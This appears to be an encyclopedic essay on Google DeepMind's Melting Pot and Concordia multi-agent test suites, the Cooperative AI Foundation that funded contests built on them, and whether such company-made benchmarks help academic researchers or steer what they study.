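# Google DeepMind's Melting Pot and Concordia in charity-funded multi-agent research

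## The two tools, the charity and the contests

Melting Pot and Concordia are free software packages from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind for studying how AI agents behave towards one another. An agent here is any program that observes its surroundings and chooses what to do next. Melting Pot (2021) places agents in small video games, and Concordia (2023) in situations described in English. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity that supports research on how AI systems cooperate with each other and with people, ran a public contest on each tool with Google DeepMind and several universities. The contests were part of NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference, in 2023 and 2024.

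### Benchmarks, dilemmas and agents

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing methods. It consists of a set of tasks, a rule for scoring them and usually some limit on what developers may see beforehand. With ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled photographs, developers train a program on one part of the collection and measure its accuracy on pictures it was not trained on. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) wrote that research on groups of learning agents had no widely accepted benchmark. They credited good benchmarks with driving progress by "channeling competition between research groups". A critic of company-made benchmarks would worry about that same influence.

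The contests concerned mixed-motive settings, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict, so cooperation benefits them but is hard to achieve. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive setting in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. The launch announcement *Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. Each passenger benefits if their own car gets them home as fast as possible, but when every car tries to do this, the road clogs up and everyone arrives late.

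Clean Up, one of Melting Pot's games, is a more exact example of this structure. Players earn reward by picking berries, but the berries stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty, and players can't pick while they are cleaning it. The table simplifies the game to two players and a single choice. The first number in each cell is A's reward and the second is B's. The numbers are invented for illustration.

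| | B cleans | B picks |
|---|---|---|
| **A cleans** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A picks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cleans, A earns 5 by picking and 3 by cleaning. If B picks, A earns 1 by picking and nothing by cleaning. A earns more by picking in either case, and so does B, so two self-interested players earn 1 each when they could have earned 3 each by cleaning. Any rewards in this order (5 > 3 > 1 > 0) create the same problem, which game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma. Over many rounds, players can get out of it by returning favours, punishing those who never clean, or avoiding partners with a bad record. A capable agent has to find such a solution without letting others exploit it.

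Melting Pot tests agents that developers train with multi-agent reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for some of the results, and adjusts itself to make the actions that led to reward more likely. In the multi-agent version, several programs learn this way in a shared world, so each program's environment changes as the others learn. This makes results hard to interpret, because a strategy that works well with familiar partners can become useless when the partners change. For example, two agents that have always taken turns cleaning a river may do badly when paired with an unfamiliar agent that never cleans it.

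A language-model agent, by contrast, is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. A developer writes code that describes the current situation to the model, adds the character's relevant memories and goals, asks what the character would do next, and passes the answer to the simulated world. The developer doesn't have to train anything, and can change the agent's behaviour by changing the code and the wording of the questions.

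### Melting Pot and Concordia

DeepMind announced Melting Pot on 14 July 2021. Its ten authors worked at DeepMind and Google Brain, two Google laboratories that merged in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. The package separates a game from the characters in it. A substrate is the world and its rules, such as the river and berries of Clean Up. A background population is a set of ready-made agents, or bots. Putting these bots into a substrate creates a scenario, which is one test. Developers may train their own agents, the focal population, in the substrate for as long as they like, but those agents first meet the bots in the test. The score is the average reward of the focal agents alone. The first release had 21 substrates and more than 85 scenarios. In the announcement, Leibo and colleagues hoped that Melting Pot would "become a standard benchmark" for the field.

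Version 2.0 followed in November 2022, from a larger team at DeepMind, Google and the California Institute of Technology. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) extended the suite to more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios. It also added roles, which let players in the same game see different things and have different actions available. The team saw AI research as divided between people who improve what systems can do and people who study the social effects, often after the fact. They wanted a test that would make the first group's work "less solipsistic" by bringing simulated societies into it early.

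Melting Pot did not cover communication and language, which Leibo and colleagues acknowledged at the outset was the largest area of existing multi-agent research missing from the suite. Concordia runs on language. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues released it in December 2023, in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, as a library of code from which others can build their own simulations. Five of the paper's ten authors had also written the original Melting Pot paper, and the group came from Google DeepMind, Google Research, the University of Toronto and the Technion in Israel. In Concordia, an agent states in plain English what it is trying to do, and a separate component, the game master, determines what happens as a result. The term "game master" comes from tabletop role-playing games, where one player narrates the world for the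 rest. The library's examples included a small-town election, a small business and a dispute over damaged property.

Concordia's makers first released it as a general simulation library, mainly for social scientists who wanted to simulate people and for companies that wanted to try out digital services on simulated users. They called it an "open invitation to the scientific community" to help work out standards for this kind of modelling, and promised to review and accept outside contributions. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, July 2025) described a redesigned version in which users assemble both the agents and the game master from interchangeable parts. It distinguished three kinds of user: "evaluationists", who want to rank AI systems, "dramatists", who want good stories, and "simulationists", who want a faithful model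 of some piece of the world. The 2024 contest was an evaluationist use of Concordia, which turned the library into a test with fixed scenarios and a ranking.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The charity grew out of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposed a field of research on how AI could help people and machines find arrangements that leave them jointly better off. Allan Dafoe, the first author, was then at the University of Oxford. His seven co-authors all worked at DeepMind, one of them jointly at the University of Waterloo in Canada. They prepared the paper for a NeurIPS workshop in December 2020. Among other things, they asked for training environments in which cooperative skills are "crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable, and measurable". They also asked for more work on mixed motives, where trust, deception and commitment become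 problems, to complement the study of agents whose interests are identical. Melting Pot met both requests seven months later, and Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel worked on both it and the 2020 paper.

The foundation was announced on 4 May 2021 in a commentary in the journal *Nature*. According to the University of Waterloo, Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz, Kate Larson and Graepel wrote the commentary. Bachrach, Larson and Graepel had been among the 2020 paper's DeepMind authors. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a web summary from GovAI, the research centre where Dafoe worked, that paper "resulted in the creation of a $15 million foundation". The prospective trustees in 2021 were Dafoe, Hadfield, Horvitz, Ruairi Donnelly and Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

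The Cooperative AI Foundation's money came from a donor that has since changed its name. On the foundation's 2021 website, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, stated that it had "committed $15 million USD". The foundation's current website gives the same sum but names the donor as Macroscopic Ventures. The Center became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to *Polaris Ventures*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The forum's entry *Cooperative AI Foundation* gives Macroscopic Ventures as the donor's present name. The donor focuses on reducing catastrophic risks from conflict and from the misuse of AI, and on the welfare of AI systems. It made about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the forum's entry *Macroscopic Ventures*.

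The Cooperative AI Foundation has depended on regular payments from one donor, Macroscopic Ventures, rather than from DeepMind. The foundation and others have called this money an endowment, but *Financial history Cooperative AI Foundation*, from the Charity Commission for England and Wales, shows no endowment income from 2022 to 2024. It shows donations of £2.42 million, £1.95 million and £2.36 million in those years. The foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2025) records $3.0 million from Macroscopic Ventures as that year's instalment of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. It also reports £2.7 million in reserves, enough for about a year and a half of spending at the 2024 rate.

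The Cooperative AI Foundation's legal purposes, as set out in the Charity Commission's *Governing document Cooperative AI Foundation*, are to advance education and research, with a focus on "cooperative intelligence" in AI systems, and to protect the public by promoting safe uses of AI. That wording leaves the trustees wide discretion over which tools and topics to support. On its website, the foundation said it planned to hold tournaments and fund the field's infrastructure, including "novel benchmark environments" and measures of cooperative success. It also gives priority to research unlikely to happen without its help. In its 2024 accounts, it expected to contribute to "setting an agenda for the field" the following year through its own research and meetings of leading researchers. The charity thus had its own ambitions to influence what others study, alongside any that DeepMind had.

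### From the contests to the 2026 fund

Organisers from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened the Melting Pot contest on 31 August 2023. In the foundation's call for entries, *Cooperative AI Contest*, they asked entrants to train a focal population for each of four substrates. They informally defined an agent's cooperative intelligence as its ability to reach its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many settings and partners. One of their stated aims was to "build consensus on metrics for cooperation".

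The Concordia contest opened on 18 September 2024, nine months after the library's release, with the University of California, Berkeley, and University College London as additional partners. This time the Cooperative AI Foundation asked each entrant for a single language-model agent that could handle many scenarios. The charity and Google DeepMind sponsored both contests. Each contest offered $10,000 in prizes, up to $50,000 in computing credits and $10,000 in travel grants, and the best entrants could become co-authors of the report on the results. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, 197 people took part in 2024, and 25 teams submitted agents for the final evaluation. The organisers' first goal that year was to build a community of researchers working on cooperation among language models, and their second was to produce better agents.

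The organisers and entrants published their findings in *Melting Pot Contest*, at NeurIPS 2024, and in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025). In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announced a research fund in which the charity and Google DeepMind are partners. That year, staff at the United Nations University also built a web interface that lets people use Concordia without programming, and released its code, as they reported in *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026).

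| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | Dafoe and colleagues complete *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* |
| 4 May 2021 | A *Nature* commentary announces the Cooperative AI Foundation |
| 30 June 2021 | The foundation becomes a company |
| 14 July 2021 | DeepMind announces Melting Pot |
| November 2022 | Melting Pot 2.0 |
| August–November 2023 | Melting Pot contest, ahead of NeurIPS 2023 |
| December 2023 | Google DeepMind releases Concordia |
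| September–December 2024 | Concordia contest, with winners announced at NeurIPS 2024 |
| December 2024 | Melting Pot contest results appear at NeurIPS |
| July–August 2025 | Technical report on Concordia 2.0, then the charity's announcement of the release |
| December 2025 | Concordia contest results |
| 11 June 2026 | Joint call for research on multi-agent safety, worth up to $10 million |

Melting Pot and Concordia may have helped the academics and independent programmers who used them to do research of their own choosing, or the tools and their contests may have steered these users towards Google DeepMind's research instead.

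## The case that shared tools are a partnership

The charity and the makers of the tools presented Melting Pot, Concordia and the two contests as help for a young field. On this view, Google DeepMind paid for software that academics needed and could hardly have built themselves. It then gave the software away and used it alongside them.

The organisers said publicly that they wanted to establish agreement on how to measure cooperation and build a community of people working on it. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, they promised to lower "financial and technical barriers" for talented researchers.

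The organisers also wanted cooperative abilities to advance faster than general ones, which they called differential progress. Many social skills can do harm as well as good. An agent that can credibly promise to keep a peace agreement can also make a credible threat, and one that understands what others want is better placed to deceive them. *Melting Pot Contest* states an interest in abilities "differentially useful for cooperation", to the extent that this is possible. It may not be possible, since Dafoe and colleagues warned in 2020 that cooperative skill can be hard to separate from coercion, and the Cooperative AI Foundation lists whether the two can be separated as a research topic. Still, this is a charity's aim more than a company's, and if the organisers were sincere, the foundation had persuaded a commercial laboratory to support it with staff and software.

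### A test suite as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. Street lighting is the usual example. The clean river in Melting Pot's game Clean Up is another, since every berry picker benefits from it, including those who never clean. Free software also fits, because a thousand groups can copy a test suite as easily as one group can.

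Building the suite takes the most work. Leibo and colleagues compared making one test environment to designing and programming a new computer game, and their first release had 21 environments. They also had to make the bots. For each one, a designer decided how it should behave, chose rewards to teach it that behavior, trained it, and watched it play 10 to 30 rounds with other bots, rejecting it if it had learned the wrong thing. The team also trained several standard types of agent on every environment, for a billion steps each, so that later users could compare their own results with these.

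A university group that did all this would pay the whole cost, while most of the benefit would go to other groups. Suppose, with invented figures, that a suite costs $1 million to build and is worth $300,000 to each of ten groups. Suppose also that learning to use someone else's suite costs a group $20,000 in staff time.

| Invented example | Total cost | Total benefit | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
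| No group builds a suite | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Each of the ten groups builds its own | $10 million | $3 million | −$7 million |
| All ten groups share one suite | $1.2 million | $3 million | +$1.8 million |

Sharing is best, but no group has a reason to start. A group that builds the suite alone loses $700,000. If the ten split the bill, each pays $100,000 and comes out $180,000 ahead. But a group that lets the other nine pay comes out $280,000 ahead, so each is tempted to wait, and the suite may never be built. A large laboratory can solve this problem if its own use of the suite is worth more than $1 million, because it will then build the suite anyway and can give away copies at very little cost.

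A charity that favours neglected work can also pay for what no single group would. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists a grant of $134,175 to MIT for the 2023 contest, and the organisers made new test material for it. The foundation also reports that researchers rewrote some Melting Pot scenarios to need less computing power, in work related to one of its grants but independent of it. A public good should work this way, with other people able to improve the free scenarios without asking for a new suite.

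The example also shows why a sceptic might distrust tools that a laboratory shares. A laboratory that builds a suite for its own use will design it around its own aims. Agapiou and colleagues' research programme was to work out the social abilities behind human cooperation and build them into AI systems, and they presented Melting Pot as a way to train such systems and measure progress. Vezhnevets and colleagues intended Concordia, among other uses, for testing apps and AI assistants, which has obvious value to a company that sells both. The organisers of the 2024 contest wrote in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that their rules "communicated to participants the designers' preferences" about what a good agent should be like.

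Defenders of the partnership can accept all of this. The suite exists because of the laboratory's interest, and users can allow for that interest because the laboratory's researchers publish it. Melting Pot also gives users a lot of freedom. Agapiou and colleagues avoided rules that would limit creativity in training, and wrote that "anything goes" as long as nobody trained on the test itself. Users can even ignore the test. For *CoDreamer* (2024), researchers trained and evaluated agents on Melting Pot's games to find out whether agents learn better when they can communicate with each other. They left out the official scenarios because they were not studying how agents cope with strangers.

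This answers the objection that the gift came with conditions, but it doesn't settle whether the gift influenced people's choice of topic. In the invented example, a group whose question fits the free suite badly might value the suite at only $50,000. The group would still gain $30,000 by adopting it, but would lose $700,000 by building a suite that fits.

### Comparable results

If two teams test their agents in different games against different bots, nobody can tell whose method is better. Leibo and colleagues thought this had held back multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each team can also choose the test that makes its method look good. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) attributes weak baselines, selective reporting and inconsistent tests in scientific machine learning to the lack of a common standard. When researchers report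 their own scores, they can retrain a model until it gets a score they like.

The usual remedy is a shared benchmark, and the 2023 contest provided one. AIcrowd, the website that hosted it, told entrants that each scenario was scored on a scale where the worst reference agent from Melting Pot 2.0 marked 0 and the best marked 1. This made scores comparable across games with very different rewards. The final ranking came from held-out scenarios, which entrants couldn't see while building their agents. In 2024 the organisers ran every entry on the same small language model, Google's Gemma 2, so that differences in score would reflect the entrants' code and not the strength of the model.

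There is some evidence that common tests produce reliable rankings. *Position* (2025), which criticises testing AI with human exams, cites the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's argument for benchmarks. When researchers recreated the test sets of ImageNet and another well-known image collection, the programs' accuracy scores changed but their ranking stayed the same. However, the ranking is stable only if all the programs learned from the same data, and this evidence comes from labelling pictures. An agent's score in Melting Pot also depends on its partners, so new bots could change the ranking even though new photographs did not.

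The freedom that defenders of the gift point to can also make results harder to compare. *CoDreamer* left out the official scenarios to keep its own research question, but its scores don't show how its agents would rank on Melting Pot's own test.

None of this requires the test to come from Google DeepMind. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, made common tasks the norm in AI in the late 1980s, using its authority and money as a funder. Today MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, maintains benchmarks that no single laboratory controls. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) gives long-term community support as a reason for placing scientific benchmarks under MLCommons governance. Cooperation researchers also had other tests to choose from. In their listing for the 2023 conference, the organisers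 of the *Melting Pot Contest* acknowledged several earlier benchmarks and contests on cooperation and said that Melting Pot expanded and generalised them.

The best reply is that somebody has to build shared tools, and no consortium or public agency had produced a broad test of mixed-motive behaviour by 2021. Without one, researchers had no neutral suite on which to compare their methods. Once a usable suite is available, building a rival costs money and splits the results between two standards. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Guidelines for Benchmarks and Evaluations* apply this reasoning to grant applicants, who must either plan to extend an existing benchmark or explain why they want to build a new one.

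That is a good reason to have used Google DeepMind's tools in 2023 and 2024, but a weaker reason to keep using them. The same guidelines included a plan to organise a "community-driven" suite of cooperation tests later in 2025, which suggests that the Cooperative AI Foundation's staff saw some value in wider ownership. The foundation's announcement of the 2026 research fund also suggests this, since it put "sandboxes and testbeds" first among four research areas and offered grants of up to $1 million to independent and academic researchers. Google DeepMind is a partner in this effort to get other people to build the tools.

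### Access for people outside large laboratories

Anyone can install Melting Pot with a single command, and its licence allows free use and modification. Leibo and colleagues supply two example programs for training agents on it. In 2023, AIcrowd gave entrants a starter kit, a simple working agent to build on, tools for debugging on their own computers, and a forum, and it promised tutorials and office hours. Most teams built their entries on the supplied agent, which suggests that the help mattered but also means that they started from the same place.

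The Concordia contest's organisers held a two-day hackathon with Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, a few days before entries opened. *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), a notice from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), advertised a tutorial and $2,000 in prizes. The shared language model also helped poorer teams. Entrants submitted only scaffolding, the code around the model that handles memory, calculation and prompts, so a rich team couldn't win by paying for a stronger model.

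Entrants from outside the famous laboratories did well in the contest. The Cooperative AI Foundation names a PhD student at Korea University as the 2024 winner and an entrant with no affiliation as the runner-up. One of the two honourable mentions went to a pair of independent entrants. The contest gave them a public result they could compare with those of university teams, though they might have found another way into the field without it.

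In 2024 contestants received a modest $33,000 of a possible $50,000 in computing support. Split evenly, the amount they received would have been about $170 per participant. In 2023 only applicants from certain countries could get computing credits. Free software, working examples and the shared model probably did more than the grants to help newcomers take part. They helped less with Melting Pot, where every team has to train its own agents. The rewrite that made its scenarios cheaper to run was meant to open them to more researchers, which suggests that computing costs were still keeping some people out.

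### Organisers and co-authors

Google DeepMind ran the contests with academics and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Four of the nine organisers in 2023 worked at Google DeepMind, and the others came from MIT and the foundation. Four professors advised them. The foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* lists 14 organisers, seven of them from Google DeepMind. The others included doctoral students from Berkeley and University College London. Rakshit Trivedi of MIT was first author on the 2023 contest's report, and Chandler Smith of the foundation and the University of Oxford was first author on the 2024 report.

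Entrants shared in the credit. The report on the 2023 contest lists nine of them as authors. The 2024 report names more than 60 on its title page, in a separate list for participants with notable contributions. A NeurIPS paper can help a student get a job or a research post, so the credit was a real reward for several months of work.

The organisers have also been open about the contests' faults. In the 2023 report, they, including the Google DeepMind staff who had built Melting Pot, wrote that some teams had found loopholes in the scoring and that it would have been better to use more than one measure of social welfare. A company that wanted only publicity for its software would have had little reason to publish this. Publishing it fits better with what Vezhnevets and colleagues wrote when they released Concordia, that standards for such simulations must be "negotiated by the community as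 a whole".

It is less clear how much entrants could negotiate. They became co-authors after competing, when the games, the bots and the scoring were already fixed. They did have some influence during the 2023 contest. After questions and complaints, the organisers allowed more development time, raised the maximum team size from five to ten, and stopped showing sample videos that could reveal a team's methods to its rivals. But the organisers kept the same four games and still ranked teams by the rewards of their own agents.

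## The case that whoever makes the tools sets the agenda

Entrants in both contests could choose how to build their agents, but not which situations those agents would face or how the organisers would score them. On the opposing view, the earlier choices of situations and scoring matter most. Agenda-setting means influencing which questions, methods and measures other researchers take up. A toolmaker can do this without instructing anyone, because researchers with little time use the test that is ready, reviewers ask for scores on it, and new students start from the code their group already has.

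The evidence for this view comes from research on benchmarks in general and on the role of companies in AI, and none of it studies Melting Pot or Concordia. Most of it concerns fixed collections of pictures or text rather than multi-agent environments, so it shows how toolmakers could influence research but not that Google DeepMind did so in this case.

### A few benchmarks from a few institutions

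In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how evenly machine-learning researchers spread their work across datasets. They used a June 2021 copy of Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links papers to their datasets. DeepMind announced Melting Pot a month later. For 133 research tasks, they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one.

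Suppose researchers in a field use its four datasets 70, 10, 10 and 10 times. The average difference between two datasets is 30 uses, and the average number of uses is 25. Dividing 30 by twice 25 gives a coefficient of 0.60, which was also the median across real tasks in 2020. After allowing for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though the rise was weaker, and perhaps absent, in research on language.

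They also traced datasets to the institutions that introduced them. Datasets from twelve institutions, including both universities and companies, accounted for more than half of 43,140 uses. Koch and colleagues suggested that benchmarks let a small elite shape the field's agenda and values, but wrote that testing this was beyond the scope of their study.

Researchers have since produced many more benchmarks for language models, but attention is still concentrated on those from a few institutions. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, scored benchmarks by their academic citations and their popularity among programmers, then divided each score among the institutions behind the benchmark. The top three of 424 institutions held about 49% of the total, and the first alone held 31%. By comparison, the institution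 that produced the most models had produced 17% of them. Google had more links to benchmarks and their authors than any other institution.

These percentages are rough. They rely on a language model's guesses about where the benchmarks' authors worked, and some of the numbers are inconsistent. Cebrian and colleagues report a standard concentration index, the sum of the squared shares, of 0.042, but a single share of 31% would alone contribute 0.096.

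Companies also do a larger share of AI research than they used to. *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, from the American think tank Brookings, reports that 38% of papers at ten leading conferences had a co-author from industry in 2020, up from 22% in 2000. Across 20 benchmarks, companies working alone or with universities had the leading model 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% of the time in 2022. Google spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019, about as much as US agencies outside defence budgeted for AI in 2021. However, a company with the leading model on a benchmark may not have made the benchmark. These figures show who can afford to compete, which is only indirect evidence about who sets the agenda.

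*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) gives more direct evidence, from about 49,800 papers at ten top conferences between 1998 and 2022. Papers with industry funding were cited more often, and they increasingly cited other industry-funded papers. Company money may have drawn researchers towards companies' topics, or companies may have funded people whose work was already popular.

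Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, Melting Pot's own field, already had a favourite test. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, a team of agents fights enemy units in a video game. Its makers complained in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) that most papers on cooperative agents used "one-off toy problems", and they hoped to provide a standard. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) reviewed 75 papers and found that 37 used SMAC. It supplied 46.9% of the evaluation data, although the papers used 29 different environments.

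### Which questions are easy to ask

A free test makes some questions cheaper to study but not others, and the choice of those questions can be fairly haphazard. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) looked at how researchers had built GLUE, a set of English-language tests that became a standard measure of "general" language understanding. GLUE's makers collected about 30 suggestions from colleagues, then removed tasks with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. Raji and colleagues called such collections "samples of convenience". GLUE helped determine what many language researchers worked on for years, although no theory of language had determined which tasks it included.

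Some sponsors choose the question deliberately. In an example from Raji and colleagues, the US government spent more than $6.5 million between 1993 and 1998 on a face recognition contest to attract researchers to a technology that the Department of Defense wanted. Netflix ran a public contest from 2006 to 2009 to get better film recommendations. The organisers of the Melting Pot and Concordia contests also said they wanted more people to work on their subject, but it is less clear whether that subject came from the charity, the company or academics who already wanted to pursue it.

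The example of SMAC suggests that Melting Pot may have broadened the questions researchers study. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) lists SMAC among the tasks where all agents are on the same side, and treats mixed-motive tasks separately. A student who used SMAC, the field's most popular test, would therefore have studied how teammates coordinate without having to ask why one of them might prefer to let the others do the work. Melting Pot made that question much easier to study.

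Tests with conflicting interests are still uncommon among well-known benchmarks. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 522 prominent AI benchmarks. Only 44 had the parties' incentives built into the test, and 27 of these involved conflicting interests. Only four of the 44 benchmarks had papers stating that the scoring checked how well an agent dealt with those incentives. Barres and colleagues then examined 523 conference papers on benchmarks that involved games or organisations, and found incentives in 194 of them. Researchers do build tests with incentives, but few become prominent. A laboratory that promotes one of the few well-known options helps the field, but it also gains more influence than it would if there were many alternatives.

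If Melting Pot influenced people's questions, research that uses it should cluster around the dilemmas its designers had already programmed. Topics that need new substrates should remain rare, even if researchers consider them important. One such topic is communication between agents, which the first release lacked. *CoDreamer* studied it on Melting Pot's games anyway, so the tool didn't prevent this work, though it may have discouraged other researchers. Concordia should have encouraged research on talk, promises and persuasion, since everything in it happens in English. It should have drawn people away from questions that depend on exact timing or movement, which a game master describes less precisely than a video game does.

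### Which measure counts as success

Researchers who share a benchmark usually share its scoring rule too, and that rule can decide who wins. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), who all worked at Google or DeepMind, re-examined the scores of about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, an eight-task successor to GLUE. They ranked the models by average score on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks, and found six different winners and almost 60 different rankings of the top three.

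They found similar instability in reinforcement learning when they compared how seven methods ranked on each of 46 Atari video games with their overall ranking. The average correlation was about 0.49, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The ranking also depended on how scores were combined. A few games in which programs score far above humans can dominate the mean, so many researchers now report the median, which can rank the methods differently.

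Putting every score on the same scale doesn't remove the problem. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be good enough for identifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. On the 2023 Melting Pot contest's scale, an agent that scores 0.5 in two games performed halfway between the worst and best reference agents in both, but it could have cooperated a lot in one game and very little in the other.

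Once people care about a ranking, they spend money and effort to rise in it. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to top benchmarks such as ARC-AGI. Academics feel pressure from reviewers. Dehghani and colleagues described some who criticise a paper for lacking results on a familiar dataset. They also checked the papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations, and every one had used GLUE. A test's maker can't create this pressure alone, because other researchers have to demand the scores.

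It is harder to show that these pressures change the direction of research. Brookings concludes that companies can increasingly set the field's direction, citing *The Benchmark Lottery* for the claim that benchmark performance affects later research. Dehghani and colleagues do argue this in the paper, but their experiments measured how much rankings changed with the choice of tasks and did not track whether a new benchmark changed what researchers worked on over time.

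If this case is right, developers who use Melting Pot will maximise the average reward of their own agents, even when this makes the other players much worse off. An agent that gains slightly by ruining its neighbours would rank above one that earns a little less and leaves everyone well off. Papers from outside the contest should also report this average, because it allows comparison with earlier work. Concordia began as a general library with no single ranking, so any such influence should come mainly from the 2024 contest and have little effect on researchers who use the library for other purposes.

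### Which methods fit the software

Researchers tend to develop methods that do well on the available test. Raji and colleagues cite computer chess as an example. In the 1960s, AI researchers concentrated on searching ahead through long sequences of moves, because this improved play, and they neglected other problems and approaches.

GLUE had a similar bias, according to Dehghani and colleagues. Seven of the eight tasks they counted required a program to relate two or more pieces of text. This favoured the Transformer, the design behind most large language models, because it can directly compare the words in one passage with those in another. Dehghani and colleagues thought that other equally reasonable tasks might have encouraged researchers to develop different designs. Transformers have since succeeded far beyond GLUE, so the benchmark may have favoured the better method.

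SMAC is a clearer warning. *SMACv2* (2022) showed that the original game had too little randomness and that agents often didn't need to deal with hidden information. It introduced a version with random starting positions and unit types, in which methods that had done very well on SMAC struggled to win. Some of the apparent progress in teamwork was probably adaptation to a predictable game. Papers at top conferences often tested on only one benchmark, so many groups could have made the same mistake at the same time.

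Example code can also affect people's choice of method. If this happened with Melting Pot, its users probably trained most of their agents by reinforcement learning, as in the supplied examples, even for problems where hand-written rules or planning would work better. Their agents would probably also resemble the baselines, the reference agents that came with the contest. If it happened with Concordia, its users probably worked mainly on prompts, memory and other scaffolding instead of training new models. The 2024 rules made this almost certain for entrants by requiring them all to use the same language model.

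Similar entries would not prove much by themselves, because newcomers copy working examples wherever they come from, and reinforcement learning was popular before Melting Pot existed. Better evidence would come from comparing researchers' work before and after they adopted a tool, or comparing their work with that of similar researchers who used something else. If people were already studying social dilemmas with the same methods, Melting Pot may have saved them time without changing the direction of their research.

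### Influence and capture

Every shared standard influences its users, including one from a university or public agency. Koch and colleagues considered some concentration on a benchmark "both necessary and healthy", because researchers have to work with a test for a while to find out whether it is any good. Cebrian and colleagues also thought this concentration made models easier to compare.

Defenders of the partnership point out that without a common test, researchers can choose one that suits their method. Dehghani and colleagues saw this problem in research on recommendation systems, which suggest films or products to users. Papers in this area use different data, divide it differently and use different scores, and in one case the ranking of the same methods changed when researchers used another score. Removing Google DeepMind's influence over the test could therefore give more influence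 to people with a direct interest in the result.

Company tools can also leave academics free to do their own work. *Study*, Eastwood's article from MIT's business school, gives the examples of PyTorch and TensorFlow, programming tools that Meta and Google developed and that universities now use widely. In the same article, the MIT researcher Nur Ahmed worried about benchmarks in particular, thinking that if industry's benchmarks won, postdoctoral researchers would be more likely to follow industry's lead than to think differently. It is reasonable to distinguish benchmarks from programming tools, because PyTorch helps people build almost any kind of learning program, while a benchmark includes a judgement about what such a program should achieve.

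Toolmakers influence a field if their choices change what other researchers do. They have captured it if researchers keep serving the toolmakers' aims at the expense of their own or the public's, and have no practical way to change course. Influence may be harmless or even useful when these aims don't conflict. If they do conflict, the damage should be limited as long as researchers can easily switch to another test.

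Koch and colleagues made a similar distinction. They saw nothing inherently unscientific in powerful institutions promoting research that benefits them, but they saw a problem when those institutions' values differ from other people's. Their example was face recognition. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the sole funders of four of the eight leading datasets, and those four accounted for about a third of all uses. One of them, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, was later withdrawn amid a privacy controversy. Researchers who used it had adopted its makers' decision about whose photographs to collect, whether or not they agreed with it.

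Melting Pot and Concordia could give rise to a conflict over whose welfare counts. A company that sells AI assistants has reason to want agents that get good results for their own users, while a charity that promotes cooperation should care just as much about the people on the other side of the deal. If the scoring consistently favoured agents that served their own users, and academics built their work around it, the charity would help fund research that undermined its purpose. The organisers have said publicly that they want more than one measure of social welfare, which is evidence against deliberate capture. But the same harm could occur unintentionally if a score was adopted for convenience and never replaced.

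Exaggerated claims for a test would make this worse. Raji and colleagues argued that when people present a narrow benchmark as a measure of general ability, researchers lose sight of how it differs from the real problem. The contests' organisers defined cooperative intelligence as an ability that works across many settings and partners, but in 2023 they measured it in four games. The ranking was a reasonable way to choose a winner, but it would be misleading if researchers or funders took it to show how cooperative the agents were in general.

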